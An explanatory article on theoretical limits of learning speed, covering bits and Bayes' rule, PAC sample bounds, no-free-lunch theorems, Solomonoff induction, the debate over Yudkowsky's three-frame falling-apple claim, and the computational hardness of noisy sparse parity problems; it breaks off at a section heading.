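# Theoretical limits on learning speed, and how close people and AI systems come to them

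## What a limit on learning speed is

A limit on learning speed is the least data, computation or feedback that any learner would need to acquire a given piece of knowledge or reach a given level of skill. The learner may be a child picking up a language, a newly hatched chick learning to recognise an object, or a computer program that adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Researchers derive these limits mathematically, mostly using information theory and statistical learning theory. They use information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, to measure how far an observation narrows down the possibilities. They use statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant in 1984, to work out how many examples a learner needs before its conclusions become reliable. A limit applies to every possible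 learner, including ones nobody has built, so even the fastest known learner may be far from it.

Arguments about AI often assume such limits without stating them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous AI researcher, criticizes two opposite views. Some people doubt that neural networks (the kind of program behind today's AI) can lead to general intelligence, because these networks need so much more data than a person does. Others imagine a superintelligence that works out nearly everything from almost no data. Both views are claims about how fast learning can go, and checking either one requires specifying what "fast" measures and what kind of limit is meant.

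### Four measures of speed, three kinds of limit

Speed can mean the number of examples a learner needs, the computation it performs, the number of times it must act or ask and wait for a response, or the calendar time that passes. Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it reaches a given level of skill with few examples.

A learner can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the game of twenty questions, one player picks a word and the other tries to identify it with twenty yes-or-no questions. Children choose each question based on the last answer, but Denker (2007) points out in *Twenty Questions* that an expert can write down all twenty in advance. If they played by post, the expert would still need twenty answers but could get them in one exchange of letters instead of twenty. Similarly, a language model can need far more text than a child hears and still get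 through it in a few months.

One kind of limit is an information limit, the smallest amount of data from which any learner could reach the answer, however much it computes. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who says that they have three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence could tell from that sentence whether the third is male or female.

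A computational limit is the least computation needed to extract an answer from data that already contain it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss a case from cryptography, the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret number (the seed) into a long stream of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed, find the one that reproduces the stream so far, and predict the rest perfectly. For an observer with a realistic budget, cryptographers conjecture, the stream of a good generator is indistinguishable from coin flips. So a fairly short stretch of digits holds the answer, and nobody can get it out. (Some much simpler patterns, the hidden parity rules, seem to be hard in the same way.)

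The last limit, the feedback limit, is set by how fast the world or a grader returns observations and results. A grower who breeds apples from seed has to wait years for a tree to fruit, and neither a better theory of apples nor a faster computer will make a seedling fruit in its first year.

### Bits, priors and Bayes' rule

Suppose a friend has picked a whole number between 1 and 1,048,576, which is 2^20, and you have to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each number is a hypothesis about what the friend picked. Asking "Is it above 524,288?" halves the candidates whichever way the answer goes, and twenty such halvings leave exactly one. No strategy can guarantee finding the number in nineteen questions. Nineteen yes-or-no answers can come out in only 2^19 ways, half as many as there are numbers, so some numbers must share the same set of answers and can't be told apart.

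Information is measured in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 2^20 equally likely hypotheses takes 20 bits, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit on average.

"Equally likely" is an assumption of the kind learning theorists call a prior, meaning whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data in question, wherever that came from. Suppose the player knows that this friend picks 7 half the time and otherwise chooses at random. The sensible first question is now "Is it 7?" Half the time the game ends there, and the other half it takes about twenty more questions, for an average of 11. Shannon's entropy gives the same number directly. It is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each one's probability times the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. The even prior has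 an entropy of 20 bits and the lopsided one about 11, so changing the prior almost halves the limit even though the friend's number and the rules stay the same.

Bayes' rule describes how a prior should change when evidence arrives:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they sum to one. These new probabilities, called the posterior, serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

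The rule becomes useful when answers are unreliable. Suppose the friend gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random, and all the numbers are equally likely again. The player asks whether the number is above 524,288 and hears "yes". The probability of hearing "yes" was 0.9 if the number is in the upper half, 0.1 if it is in the lower half, and 0.5 overall. So each upper number's probability is multiplied by 1.8, and each lower number's falls to a fifth of what it was. Because the lower numbers' probabilities don't fall to zero, the player can no longer cross any of them off.

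If every question splits the remaining probability evenly, nine answers in ten multiply the true number's probability by 1.8, and one in ten cuts it to a fifth. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, those changes are +0.85 and −2.32, and their weighted average is +0.53. The true number starts at a probability of 1 in 2^20, so its probability has to rise by 20 bits, which takes about 20 / 0.53, or 38, questions. Shannon proved that no scheme of questions can get more information from such answers. *Introduction to Information Theory* (MacKay, 2003) gives the general formula for answers that are wrong with probability f, 1 − [f log₂(1/f) + (1−f) log₂(1/(1−f))], and calculates 0.53 bits per answer for f = 0.1.

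Simply repeating questions falls well short of that limit. Asking each of the twenty questions three times and going with the majority takes 60 questions, and since a majority of three is still wrong 2.8% of the time, the player gets all twenty right in only about 57% of games. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that a player who keeps track of the probabilities by Bayes' rule does much better. The number of questions grows as the entropy divided by the information per answer, plus a smaller term that depends on how confident the player needs to be. For one version of the game, in which each question names a point in a network and the reply points towards the target, their bound for 2^20 equally likely points and 95% confidence is about 48 questions on average. The figure of 38 is the leading term of that bound, and the remainder comes from the confidence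 requirement.

The player who does all this without mistakes is an ideal learner, a reasoner that updates a stated prior exactly by Bayes' rule and has unlimited computation. No other learner predicts better on average over the problems the prior describes, so the ideal learner's performance is the information limit. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) build a theory of machine learning on this ideal. They follow a maxim they take from Shannon, "information first, then computation", which means working out what is possible before considering how much computation it takes. They cite experiments suggesting that ordinary neural-network training can come close to the trade-off between data and error that their theory sets.

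The idealisation leaves out the work of computing consequences, which is a large part of learning for a real learner with limited computation. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman play at board games by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Finzi and colleagues observe that it is hard to show in information-theoretic terms that AlphaZero learned anything, because the rules of a game already determine the best moves, and an observer with unlimited computation would know them all on reading the rules. An information limit alone can therefore make a task look far easier than it is.

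### How many examples are enough

Most learners cannot choose their questions. A program that learns to filter junk mail gets whatever messages arrive, each with a label, and has to find a rule that will sort the next ones. Learning theory has a basic guarantee for this situation. Suppose the learner has a finite list H of candidate rules, the correct rule is on the list, and the learner picks any rule that fits all m examples it has seen. Then with probability at least 1 − δ that rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of future cases, provided that

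m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules on the list and ln is the natural logarithm. The examples have to come independently and at random from the same source as the future cases. Learning theorists call this style of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC: δ takes care of "probably" and ε of "approximately".

Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove the result in a few lines in *COS 511*, lecture notes from a Princeton course. A rule counts as bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and gets m random examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are no more than |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H| × (1 − ε)^m. A large enough m makes this less than δ.

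With 2^20 rules, an error of at most 1% and 95% confidence, the calculation gives (13.9 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 1,700 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 70 examples, while halving the allowed error doubles the total.

The figure is 1,700, even though a player who picks the questions can identify one of 2^20 possibilities with 20, because random examples become less informative as the learner improves. Once the remaining rules agree with the truth 98% or 99% of the time, nearly every new example confirms what all of them predict. A label that the learner could already predict with 99% confidence provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average.

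But the 1,700 is also a worst-case figure. The guarantee has to hold for any list of that size and any source of examples, including one where a bad rule errs on just over 1% of cases and so takes as many examples as possible to rule out. If every wrong rule instead disagrees with the true one on half of all examples, each example eliminates about half the remaining wrong rules, and the same argument shows that 25 examples suffice for the same list length and confidence. That problem needs at least 20 examples, because with only 19 one-bit labels, and all the rules equally likely beforehand, no learner can name the right one more than half the time. An upper bound such as 1,700 or 25 is a number of examples with which some learner will succeed, though fewer might be enough. No learner can succeed with fewer examples than a lower bound such as 20. Only a lower bound is therefore a limit on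 learning speed, although a pessimistic upper bound is easily mistaken for one.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, make this complaint about PAC theory as a whole. A worst-case guarantee lets the source of the data change with the number of examples, m, so for every sample size there is a new source whose bad rules err just rarely enough to go undetected. Error under such a guarantee shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. In practice the source stays the same as the learner collects more examples, and then, for any finite list of rules, the error falls exponentially. They prove that with a fixed source the error can only decline exponentially, in proportion to 1/m, or with no guaranteed rate. The 1/m rate is therefore sometimes unavoidable even when the source is fixed. For rules of the form "yes above some cut-off, no below it", with the cut-off anywhere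 on a line, every learner has some fixed source of examples on which it does no better than 1/m.

There are infinitely many cut-off rules, so the formula containing ln|H| gives no finite answer for them. The theory can still handle them because most of these rules are indistinguishable on any actual data. Four points on a line have sixteen possible patterns of yes and no, but cut-off rules can produce only five of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this observation to define what is now called the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off labels the lower of two points yes and the higher no. For intervals on a line it is 2. A list of 2^20 rules can have a VC dimension of at most 20, so the measure also covers the finite case.

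If d is the VC dimension, the number of examples needed in the worst case is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε. The lower bound is decades old, but no learner was known to match it up to a constant factor until Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). Choosing any rule that fits the examples, as in the guarantee above, can require more examples by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, according to the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

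### No free lunch

All of these results take the list of rules as given. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show what happens when a learner has only data, with no list and no assumptions. Averaged over all possible situations, with equal weight on each, every learning method does equally well, and none beats guessing.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with a small example. Someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier bowls, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories of tasty and nasty bowls. A prediction method specifies a guess for each of the seven possible pasts (nothing yet, one tasty bowl, one nasty bowl, and so on), so there are 2^7, or 128, possible methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three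 histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. A method that expects a tasty bowl after two nasty ones therefore makes as many mistakes across the eight histories as a method that expects another nasty one.

The catch is in the equal weights. Treating all eight histories as equally likely means treating the bowls as fair coin flips, and then yesterday's oatmeal holds zero bits about today's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, and it is hard to disagree. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar point about practice: how much the theorem matters depends on how well a learner's assumptions fit the problems the world actually poses, and where the data have a simple structure, a preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from them. (Solomonoff induction is the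 best-known attempt to make such a preference exact.)

A method that draws conclusions from data must still have a built-in preference for some conclusions over others, which machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias and which amounts to a prior. Researchers usually choose between methods by testing them on data they held back, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that this practice must also correspond to a bias towards particular beliefs about which patterns the world contains. The PAC guarantee is consistent with this, because the list H is itself an explicit bias.

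The question "how fast can one learn?" therefore has no answer until we specify a prior. Finding the friend's number took 20 questions on average under one prior and 11 under another. It would take none under a prior that gave the right number probability 1, and no amount of evidence would be enough under a prior that gave it probability 0, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability and zero times anything is still zero.

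*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that, barring absurd luck, the knowledge in a good prior has to come from natural selection over countless generations, a designer, or earlier data. The lucky exception would be a neural network whose random starting values happened to equal those of a fully trained one. It would know a great deal without having learned anything. Anyone comparing a person with a machine therefore has to decide whether to count the process that produced each one's priors as part of its learning.

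### Where AI systems get their priors

Present-day language models get most of their prior from data, and they learn in more than one way. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, mostly text. The text is split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Each prediction error slightly changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour.

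In in-context learning, a user shows the finished model a few examples of an unfamiliar task, and the model adapts within that session without changing its parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes pretraining as supplying a prior over tasks, and the examples in the prompt as narrowing down which task it is, much as answers narrow down the friend's number. That would explain why a few examples can be enough when the task resembles something in the pretraining data, and why the ability is fragile when it doesn't. According to *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the remaining uncertainty about the task limits performance at this stage, and pretraining alone does not remove it. The same model can therefore learn very slowly in pretraining and very quickly in context.

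Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards for one's own attempts instead of from worked examples. AlphaZero learned this way, from wins and losses. Developers of language models mostly use it after pretraining, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied at that stage. The learner has to produce an attempt before it can get a reward, so the feedback limit slows reinforcement learning in a way that it does not slow pretraining, where the text already exists.

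With these distinctions, we can ask two questions about any learning task. Given a stated prior, what is the least data, computation and feedback with which any learner could succeed? And how close do people, animals and AI systems come to that minimum?

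## The falling apple: what three video frames could tell an ideal reasoner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) to make a well-known claim about how little data a learner could need. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, and astronomers read the pattern as a string of bits. About 4.2 million bits arrive over a month and a half. Analysts notice that the string nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, so they lay it out as a grid, and over the following years they work out that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives in which the objects have moved slightly. From the third, physicists work out the accelerations, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly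 what they will see.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's mechanics might be ahead of it, but the superintelligence would be directly considering it. The first frame might even be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

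He gives two reasons. The physics of our universe is not very complicated in absolute terms, and mathematicians often invent the tools for a theory before anyone needs them, as Bernhard Riemann did with curved geometry. Yudkowsky accepts that there is an information limit, because one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks people hear that a limit exists and assume it is near the scale they are used to. He points out that a supernova's power output is also limited, yet still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to the information limit either. He uses Solomonoff induction to show how high that limit is.

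### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting a sequence without knowing what kind of process produces it. The method applies Bayes' rule to an enormous list of hypotheses, with a prior that favours simple ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces the use of many hypotheses to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, and the preference for simple ones to Occam's razor.

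The ideal reasoner first writes everything observed so far as a string of bits. It then considers every program for a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. It gives each program a prior weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. It runs all the programs and discards those whose output does not begin with the observed string. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output bit is 1.

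Suppose the string so far is 01010101. One surviving program prints "01" forever, and another prints "01" four times and then only ones. If the second program is 12 bits longer, it has 1/4,096 of the first one's weight. If these were the only two programs left, the reasoner would assign a probability of 4,096/4,097 to the next bit being 0.

This prior avoids the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that every possible sequence of data is equally likely. Solomonoff in effect treats every sequence of coin tosses as equally likely, then runs the tosses as a computer program to produce the data. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) observes that this extra step is enough to escape the theorems, because a simple, regular output comes from many more coin-toss sequences than an irregular one does.

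Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the guarantee that Solomonoff proved for the method in 1978. Let μ be the true process, which may involve chance, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. (This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity.) At each step, take the difference between the reasoner's probability for the next bit and the true probability, and square it. Then

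expected sum of all the squared errors, forever ≤ K(μ) × (ln 2) / 2

The proof is short. The true process is on the list with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so the reasoner always gives the actual data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that the truth gives them. However long the data get, the truth can therefore never beat the reasoner by more than a factor of 2^K(μ). The natural logarithm of that factor is at most K(μ) × ln 2, and it splits into one term for each bit of data. Each term is on average at least twice the squared error at that step, so the squared errors can add up to no more than half of K(μ) × ln 2. (The exact bound on the logarithm includes a further constant that depends on the choice of computer.)

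If a program of 1,000 bits generates a fully predictable sequence, the squared errors in the reasoner's predictions sum to at most 347. Each wrong guess adds at least a quarter to that sum, because the reasoner guesses a bit wrongly only when it has given the right answer a probability of one half or less. So it can make at most 1,386 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the same result as about 1.4 errors per bit of program.

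The best support for Yudkowsky's position is that the number of mistakes an ideal reasoner makes depends on how complex the world is and doesn't grow with the number of observations or rival theories. One uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel webcam frame contains about 7 million bits, while the basic equations of physics might fit into a few thousand.

However, K(μ) has to cover the whole process that produces the pixels, including the apple, the lighting and the camera, which take far more bits to describe than the law of gravity does. The bound also limits total error over all time, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction will be accurate. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* gives the example of a source that repeatedly sends the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound allows up to about a million errors, although anyone would expect the third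 picture to match the first two. A refined bound counts only the information still missing after the first picture, so it is small. Finally, the bound applies only to prediction, and a reasoner can forecast the fourth frame almost perfectly with no idea which theory of gravity is true.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. The list of programs is infinite, some of them run forever without producing any more output, and no general procedure can identify which ones. A computer could run more programs for longer, and its estimate of the total weight behind a string would rise towards the true value, but there would be no way to tell how large the remaining error was. Practical substitutes lose some accuracy by restricting the search or by penalizing programs for their running time as well as their length.

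The method also depends on the choice of universal computer. Switching computers can change the length of the shortest program for a string by as much as the length of a translator between them, and for any string there is a contrived computer on which its complexity is a single bit. With enough data, the choice has little effect on predictions. But *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* acknowledges that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translator. Three video frames are longer than a typical translator, but the difference in length between Newton's theory and Einstein's may well not be, in which case the choice of computer could determine which theory starts with the higher probability.

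### Three frames in numbers

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is true of a Solomonoff reasoner before it has seen any frames, because it gives every computable hypothesis, including relativity, some weight from the start. The claim becomes interesting for a superintelligence with finite resources, which can consider only a shortlist of hypotheses. Then we need to know how much the frames would raise relativity's rank.

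If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple's heights in three successive frames are y₁, y₂ and y₃, its acceleration is (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / (1/30)². For an apple near the ground, the numerator is 1.1 centimetres. With pixels one millimetre wide that is 11 pixels, so even a cheap camera would show that the apple is speeding up. But three heights are just enough to determine a starting position, a starting speed and an acceleration, so checking whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. The reasoner also gets the acceleration in pixels per frame squared, and doesn't yet know how big a pixel is or how long a frame lasts.

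Relativity changes Newton's prediction by a fraction of about GM/(Rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. An apple released from rest falls 2.2 centimetres between the first frame and the third, so the correction is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is smaller than an atom and about 65 million times smaller than the pixel. A sharper camera wouldn't necessarily help, because the reasoner must estimate the strength of gravity from the same video, and a tiny change to that estimate would account for most or all of the difference.

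By Bayes' rule, data shift the odds between two theories only if the theories assigned those data different probabilities. Newton's and Einstein's theories assign practically the same probability to every pixel of the fall, so the odds between them barely change. If relativity takes 50 more bits to write down, it starts out less probable by a factor of 2^50, about a quadrillion, and that factor is practically the same after three frames or three thousand. Both theories do gain on rivals that predict something else, such as an apple that drifts at a steady speed. That part of Yudkowsky's claim holds, and he did say that Newton's theory might be the more probable of the two.

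### A physicist's objections

In a long critique published in 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal interpreted Yudkowsky's claim as stronger than its wording. On this reading, three frames would make Newton's gravity highly probable, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would make relativity fairly probable. titotal defended this reading by arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations, so merely having them among one's hypotheses would be no achievement.

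titotal grants that the first few frames are very informative. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple might reveal solid objects in three dimensions, and a third might reveal acceleration. After that, the returns fall off quickly, because each new frame mostly repeats what the reasoner could already predict. The number of raw bits is a poor guide to the amount of useful information, and a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no better than one from a toy camera.

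The more damaging objection is that a falling apple doesn't show masses attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple some ten billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

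So the video shows things accelerating downwards together but doesn't show why. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's explanation, the reasoner has to suppose an object out of shot about 10^25 times as massive as anything in view. The evidence that distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could photograph only during an eclipse. titotal also reveals at the end of the post that both sample pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

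Some readers on the forum LessWrong replied that a planet out of shot was a fairly natural idea for anyone who had thought of attraction. They also thought an inverse-square law was natural in three dimensions, because any influence weakens that way as it spreads evenly from a point. titotal accepted that the inverse square was worth considering but asked what in the three frames suggested that the force varied with distance.

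Another reader questioned whether relativity is the more complicated theory. Its equations are compact for anyone fluent in curved geometry, and a short law can still need a long program to simulate it quickly, so the convenience of Newton's formula in a physics engine isn't evidence that it is simpler. titotal eventually agreed that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for a reasoner with three pictures. The reader declined to defend the three-frame claim. The exchange was about the prior odds, which are all that separates the two theories here, as the calculation above shows. I would add to the relativists' side that the accelerating spaceship, which titotal offers as a rival to gravity, is close to the thought experiment from which Einstein started.

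Other readers suggested that the light in the frames, rather than the fall, might lead to the laws of electromagnetism and from there to relativity, through clues such as colours, shadows and refraction in the water drops on the apple. titotal answered that a webcam reduces light to three numbers per pixel, which is far too few to reconstruct a spectrum. According to another comment, a Solomonoff reasoner has to explain pixels, so each hypothesis needs a law of physics plus a description of how that law leads to a camera pointing at an apple. The description is much longer than the law. The reasoner might therefore prefer a clumsier law if it allowed a shorter description, and with only three frames that seems more likely.

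### Starting from nothing

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, written soon after titotal's post, makes a different objection. It argues that no superintelligence could discover gravity from three frames, even if they contain enough information to do so.

The argument is that a learner builds each inference out of earlier ones. A child multiplies by repeated addition, then memorises the one-digit multiplication table, then uses it to multiply long numbers. The child can't learn to exponentiate before learning to multiply. Getting from pixels to gravity would likewise require concepts of objects, movement, light and distance. If a system skipped some of these steps, either it already knew something or the steps were unnecessary. So there must be a minimum number of steps between knowing nothing and knowing about gravity. The conclusion is that intelligence consists mostly of stored abstractions,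 that a superintelligence with no knowledge is a contradiction, and that training any AI system must be slow and use a lot of data.

The post's example of a computational limit is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The map determines the answer, but checking every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe has existed. Cleverer programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities, so the example is weaker than it looks. There are better examples of computational limits, some proven and some conjectured.

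The author concedes that the comparison with hard computational problems is imperfect, because nobody has stated "discover gravity" as a precise problem. The author also accepts that the computation required might grow only in proportion to the data, though probably with a large constant factor. The post never defines "slow". A commenter pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much prior knowledge people can inherit through it. This surprised the author, who allowed that smaller learning systems might be possible but maintained that the process of turning DNA into a brain adds further information. The author would not be surprised if people were close to the maximum data efficiency, or far from it.

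One commenter agreed that limits exist but thought they were surprisingly high compared with the speed of people and animals. Computers also have limits on how fast they can multiply, but the commenter still wouldn't bet on all of humanity against a ZX81, a home computer from 1981, in a multiplication contest. This seems right as far as it goes. The argument from sequential steps shows that the minimum time is above zero, but a machine that performs billions of steps a second can get through a long sequence quickly.

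Another commenter brought up AlphaZero, which within an afternoon had rediscovered about 400 years of human chess theory and gone beyond it. The author, discussing the related game of Go, answered that good moves come from abstractions built up over a huge number of games. Both are right, because the commenter was measuring speed by time and the author by the number of games. A third commenter proposed a weaker version of the thesis, that a learner needs either a lot of good data or a lot of computation, and it is easier to defend.

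AlphaZero could replace data with computation because it had the rules of the game, which determine who wins. A reasoner with three frames of a falling apple can simulate any number of candidate universes, but it can't learn from the simulations which one is ours.

### A contest to decode an alien file

In June 2022 a LessWrong user tested a small version of Yudkowsky's story. Readers received a binary file, supposedly forwarded by a friend at NASA, and had two weeks to find a short program that generates it, but they needed only two days.

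The file consisted of 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, or about 134,000 bits. The generating program started with a queue of three numbers, 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and worked along it. If the next two numbers were both between −2 and 2, it added three numbers to the end of the queue: their product plus one, their difference, and the same difference with the sign reversed. Otherwise it added half of the next number and moved on by one. One participant recognised that the file used the standard computer format for decimal numbers, others spotted pairs such as 1.15 and −1.15, and the winner noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones. The winner's program reproduced the file exactly.

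The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but also thought the puzzle had been too easy. Programmers already know the number format, so the solvers started with a very helpful prior. The file also recorded everything the program did, whereas a video records a few indirect effects of a much larger system.

The layout of an unknown message may be easier to recover than its meaning. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, reported on a method that looks for order in a string of bits and could reveal the number and size of the message's dimensions. It might, for example, help a recipient arrange the 1,679 bits that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974 into the drawing they encode. In a related LessWrong discussion, an engineer pointed out that a file of pressure readings looks the same whether the unit is kilopascals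 or pounds per square inch. People who decode unknown formats, the engineer added, usually do it by changing an input and watching what happens to the file, but this is impossible with a finished recording.

The organiser's follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that works only with whole numbers and simple logic but takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The organiser set it partly to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs from their output, and would have been shocked if anyone had solved it. By May 2024 nobody had posted a solution beneath it.

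## Hidden parity rules: when the data suffice but the computation does not

Even a program far shorter than the ones in those puzzles can be hard to recover from its output. Suppose each example is a row of 50 random bits, labeled 1 if the sum of bits 3, 17 and 41 is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner sees the rows and labels, knows that three bits matter, and has to work out which three. Learning theorists call this a sparse parity problem. "Parity" refers to whether the sum is odd or even, and "sparse" means that only a few of the bits matter.

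There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible subsets, so identifying one takes about 14.3 bits, and 14 clean labels can't always be enough. Any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all possible rows, so on average 0.6 wrong subsets remain after 15 examples and only 0.02 after 20. So 15 to 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right subset.

A partly correct guess about which bits matter predicts the labels no better than a completely wrong one. If a learner guesses bits 3, 17 and 40 and two of them are right, its predictions are still correct exactly half the time, the same as if all three were wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner that judges its guesses by their accuracy therefore gets no useful feedback until it finds exactly the right subset.

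With 19,600 candidates this hardly matters, since a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second. But with 1,000 bits and a subset of ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates. Identifying the right one takes only 78 bits of information, so 80 to 90 clean examples would usually be enough. Yet a machine that tested a billion candidates a second would need about eight million years to try them all.

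### Elimination, and what noise does to it

When the labels are clean, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, is much faster than trying every candidate. For example, adding 1011 (label 1) and 1010 (label 0) bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, and adding their labels the same way gives 0001 with label 1, so the fourth bit belongs to the subset. Gaussian elimination combines examples like this systematically until it has isolated every bit. For 1,000 bits, it needs slightly more than a thousand examples and roughly a billion elementary steps, which take a laptop about a second. It uses more than ten times as many examples as the information limit requires, but avoids the eight million years needed to try every candidate.

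Now suppose that one label in ten is wrong, at random. The information limit barely moves. Such a label still provides 0.53 bits, so the limit for the larger problem rises from about 78 examples to about 147. Elimination, however, stops working, because each addition also combines the errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, give the exact rule. If each label is wrong with probability f, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

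1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2f)^s

When each label has a 10% chance of being wrong (f = 0.1), a sum of two labels is right 82% of the time and a sum of ten labels 55% of the time. With 1,000 bits, elimination typically adds up about 500 rows, so the resulting label is right with probability about 1/2 + 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that adds up fewer labels but needs more data. It cuts each row into blocks and groups the rows that have the same last block. Adding one row from each group to the others in that group turns the block into zeros, and the algorithm then moves on to the next block. When only one block is left, some of the rows contain a single 1, and the label of such a row indicates whether that bit is in the subset. Each round doubles the number of original labels in a sum, so four rounds combine only 16 labels. The result is right 51.4% of the time, and the algorithm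 can repeat the procedure on new examples until the majority is clear.

For 1,000 bits, their settings give five blocks of 200 bits, and filling the groups takes on the order of 2^200 examples. That is far fewer than the 2^1000 subsets exhaustive search would have to consider if the subset could be any size, but still too many to be practical. In general, the method takes 2^O(n/log n) time and examples for n bits, and *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) still gives this as the best known running time when the subset can be large. When the subset is small, researchers believe the work must grow roughly like n^k, where k is the number of bits in the subset, even if very few of the labels are wrong.

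There has been more progress on a related problem, in which the secret may involve any of the n bits but each example contains only k ones. In *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, Bangachev (2026) extends a 2009 algorithm, whose connection to the problem he found with the help of AI. With 1,000 unknown bits, four ones per example, and one wrong label in 250, a fast algorithm can now tell the labels from coin flips using about 16,000 examples, down from about 63,000, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm with unlimited time would need about 2,000.

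### Learners that use only averages

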